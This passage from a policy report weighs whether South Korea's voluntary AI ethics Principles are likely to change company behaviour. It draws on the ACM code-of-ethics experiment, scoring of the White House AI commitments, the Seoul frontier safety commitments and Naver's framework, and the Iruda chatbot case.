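The press release suggests that the Principles add few terms that a company of LG's size doesn't already use, but it describes plans and can't establish how LG's products changed. The Principles offer more to firms that have never appointed anyone to consider these questions, and those firms also most need the missing guide.

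### Does reading a code change decisions?

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an American experiment that tested whether people make better decisions after reading a code of ethics, which is the simplest way such a code might work. The experiment used the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, an international society for computing professionals. The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience.

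Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on the association's code, and showed them a short version. They told the others only that it rested on strong ethical standards. Everyone then chose between two actions, or answered "unsure", in 11 situations based on real dilemmas. In one, a developer could copy work onto a personal hard drive to continue at home, or stay late at the office.

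The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. The result was the same when the researchers counted only students who had opened the full code or spent at least 30 seconds on the page describing the company. Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the researchers, said in a release from NC State (2018) that they "were unable to find any effect" on developers' decisions.

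The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. In one situation about intellectual property, 35 of the 49 professionals who saw the code (71%) chose a particular action, compared with 28 of the 56 who did not see it (50%). With groups of this size and 11 situations, a gap like that can arise by chance. The control group had also heard that the company valued ethics, which may have reduced the difference. Pre-2018 studies of business decisions had mixed results, and several found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code.

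Awareness of a real scandal was more clearly associated with people's choices. One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions case, in which engineers programmed cars to pollute less when they detected a test. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal said they would write such software, and students who did not mention it were more willing to. Students who follow the news may differ from others in other ways, so knowledge of the scandal may not explain the gap. Still, the finding somewhat supports the ministry's plan to put worked cases in its guide, since a developer may learn more from an account of what went wrong at one company than from a sentence on accountability.

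The experiment tested individuals who had briefly read a code of ethics. Its results do not apply to a company where managers require a checklist before release, because a developer's choice there depends on more than memory and goodwill.

### The White House commitments

Evidence about companies comes from the United States. In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as testing models, protecting them from theft and labelling AI-made content. Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what all 16 had done to meet the commitments.

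The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its models' limitations. For each company, they looked for evidence of each indicator in what the company itself had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% and settled the rest with their colleagues.

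The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%, although Apple had had only five months since signing. The scores varied widely by subject:

| Commitment or indicator | Result | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting what a model can do | All 16 companies | Companies want to advertise their models |
| Labelling AI-made audio and images | 84% average among the eight companies that make such models | An industry standard already existed |
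| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% average | Policies on outside research were unclear and uneven |
| Sharing information with the government | Two companies | Required a separate agreement |
| Protecting model weights | 17% average; 11 companies scored zero | Secrecy, and some companies develop few models |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The paper's summary gives an average score of 17% for protecting them, but its results section gives 22.9%. The 17% figure fits the individual scores the paper reports.

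The scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. A company that scored zero may have protected its weights well but kept the details private, which would be reasonable for a security measure.

The scores also cannot establish that the commitments changed anything, because Wang and colleagues had no comparable scores from before 2023. A company that had tested its models for years could sign, carry on as before and score well. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined two months later. The researchers suspect that the commitments already suited the first group's business better.

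Companies did best on commitments that cost little, helped to sell the product or had a technical standard behind them. Some of the Principles' suggestions are of this kind, such as explaining what a system is for. Others, such as repeated checks for bias and prompt remedies for people who are not customers, cost money and bring in little.

Wang and colleagues recommend commitments that are precise, suited to each type of company, and publicly verifiable. For example, companies could report, six months after signing, what they had done. The Principles fall short on all three counts. The annex separates providers from users, but it gives a firm that cleans data the same list as one that trains large models. No company has signed the Principles, so an outside researcher would not know which companies to score.

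### The Seoul commitments and Naver

South Korea helped arrange a more specific set of promises in 2024. It hosted an international AI safety summit with Britain, and on 21 May the two governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in a database of AI policies, names 16 organisations that had agreed to them, two of them South Korean (Naver and Samsung Electronics). More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

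Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure severe risks and what level of risk it would consider intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Details of these thresholds were due before a summit in France in early 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields' summary, *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

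By March 2025, shortly after that summit, at least ten of the original 16, including Naver, had published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the American research group METR. It is unclear whether Samsung Electronics met the deadline.

This is a better record than the White House scores might suggest, although publishing a document is easier than scoring well on 30 indicators. The promise also cannot have prompted all ten frameworks, since Anthropic and OpenAI had published their first versions in 2023. Naver released its framework in June 2024, a month after the summit, and is the best South Korean example of a company doing something specific after a voluntary promise. It may already have been preparing the framework, since a month is a short time to write one.

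Outsiders could easily check compliance because each company had signed up by name to publish a document by a deadline. Whether a company follows its framework is harder to check, and there is no known outside review of whether Naver has kept to its own. Each company also sets its own thresholds, so a cautious company may bind itself more tightly than a careless one.

### The Iruda chatbot

South Korea's best-known AI ethics scandal began the same week the government presented the 2020 Standards. In late December 2020, the start-up ScatterLab launched Iruda (also known in English as Lee Luda), a chatbot with the personality of a 20-year-old woman. It attracted hundreds of thousands of users.

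ScatterLab withdrew its chatbot Lee Luda within about three weeks of its launch, over the chatbot's offensive remarks and the private messages in its training data. Some of those messages came from an app where people had uploaded them for relationship advice.

The 2020 Standards already covered privacy, respect for diversity and data management, so ScatterLab's conduct conflicted with several of the ten requirements. But the company had collected the data and built its chatbot, Iruda, before the final text existed. The case illustrates how little effect a newly published text can have on a product that is ready for release, but it does not prove that the Standards would have failed with more time.

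ScatterLab stopped its chatbot, Iruda, because of public anger and the risk of further harm. The company was penalized under privacy law for misusing data, but not for the chatbot's insults. A voluntary norm could have addressed the insults, and ScatterLab later produced a draft ethics checklist in June 2022. Cha reports that the company intended to follow the checklist on its own initiative and was testing a second version of Iruda at the time.

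By then ScatterLab had strong reasons to cooperate, since it had paid a fine and needed the public to trust a chatbot with the same name. The checklist could also be specific because it concerned one kind of product. There is no known independent evaluation of whether the checklist made the second version safer, and any improvement could also have come from new data or better filters.

### What makes a voluntary norm effective

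The table compares the norms by how easily an outsider could hold someone to them.

| Norm | Who took it on | Task | What outsiders can check | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 16 named companies | Mixed; often vague | Whatever companies publish | Average score of 53% |
| Seoul commitments | 16 named companies at first | Publish a safety framework by early 2025 | The framework | At least ten of the 16 published one |
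| ScatterLab's checklist | One company | Check a chatbot | Little | No known evaluation |
| Kakao's rules | One company | Check each AI service in three stages | Little so far | Too early to judge |
| The Principles | No company by name | General roles | No required evidence | Too early to judge |

Naming a company and a specific task seems to matter most, because otherwise nobody can say who has failed to do what. A deadline keeps a company from postponing the work indefinitely. Public evidence lets customers, journalists and researchers put pressure on companies that fall behind. A buyer, a regulator or anyone else with power over a company can also apply pressure. ScatterLab wrote its checklist after a regulator fined it, and suppliers of public chatbots will probably follow the Interior Ministry's standards because they want the contracts.

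The Principles have none of these features yet, but the Science Ministry could add most of them without a new law. It could invite companies to adopt the self-checklist publicly, name those that do, and ask each to publish its answers within six months. A small firm might answer ten questions and Kakao a hundred, following the principle that powerful actors should bear more responsibility. The self-regulatory bodies that the lawyer Lee Sang-jik proposes could check a sample of the answers.

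Companies would have reasons to refuse. Publishing an answer such as "we do not test for bias by age" could lead to a lawsuit or bad publicity, while a competitor that refused would reveal nothing. Some would also see a public register as a step towards regulation. The more a voluntary norm requires, the fewer companies are likely to volunteer, and those that do may be the ones that least need to change. The government could offset this by giving participants preference in public contracts.

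Without such additions, the Principles will probably affect companies differently depending on their size and interests. Large companies with ethics staff will adjust their internal rules, as Kakao has done. Companies that sell to the government will follow whatever it specifies. Small firms will do little until they have a guide they can use in an afternoon. Few companies of any size will voluntarily adopt the expensive suggestions, such as telling authors which works they used in training.

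Changes in company behavior will be hard to measure because no known survey covers what South Korean companies did before August 2026. If 60% of AI providers say in 2028 that they check for bias, nobody will know whether the figure was 20% or 55% before the Principles. The ministry could still collect a rough baseline by asking companies about their current practices when it releases the self-checklist.
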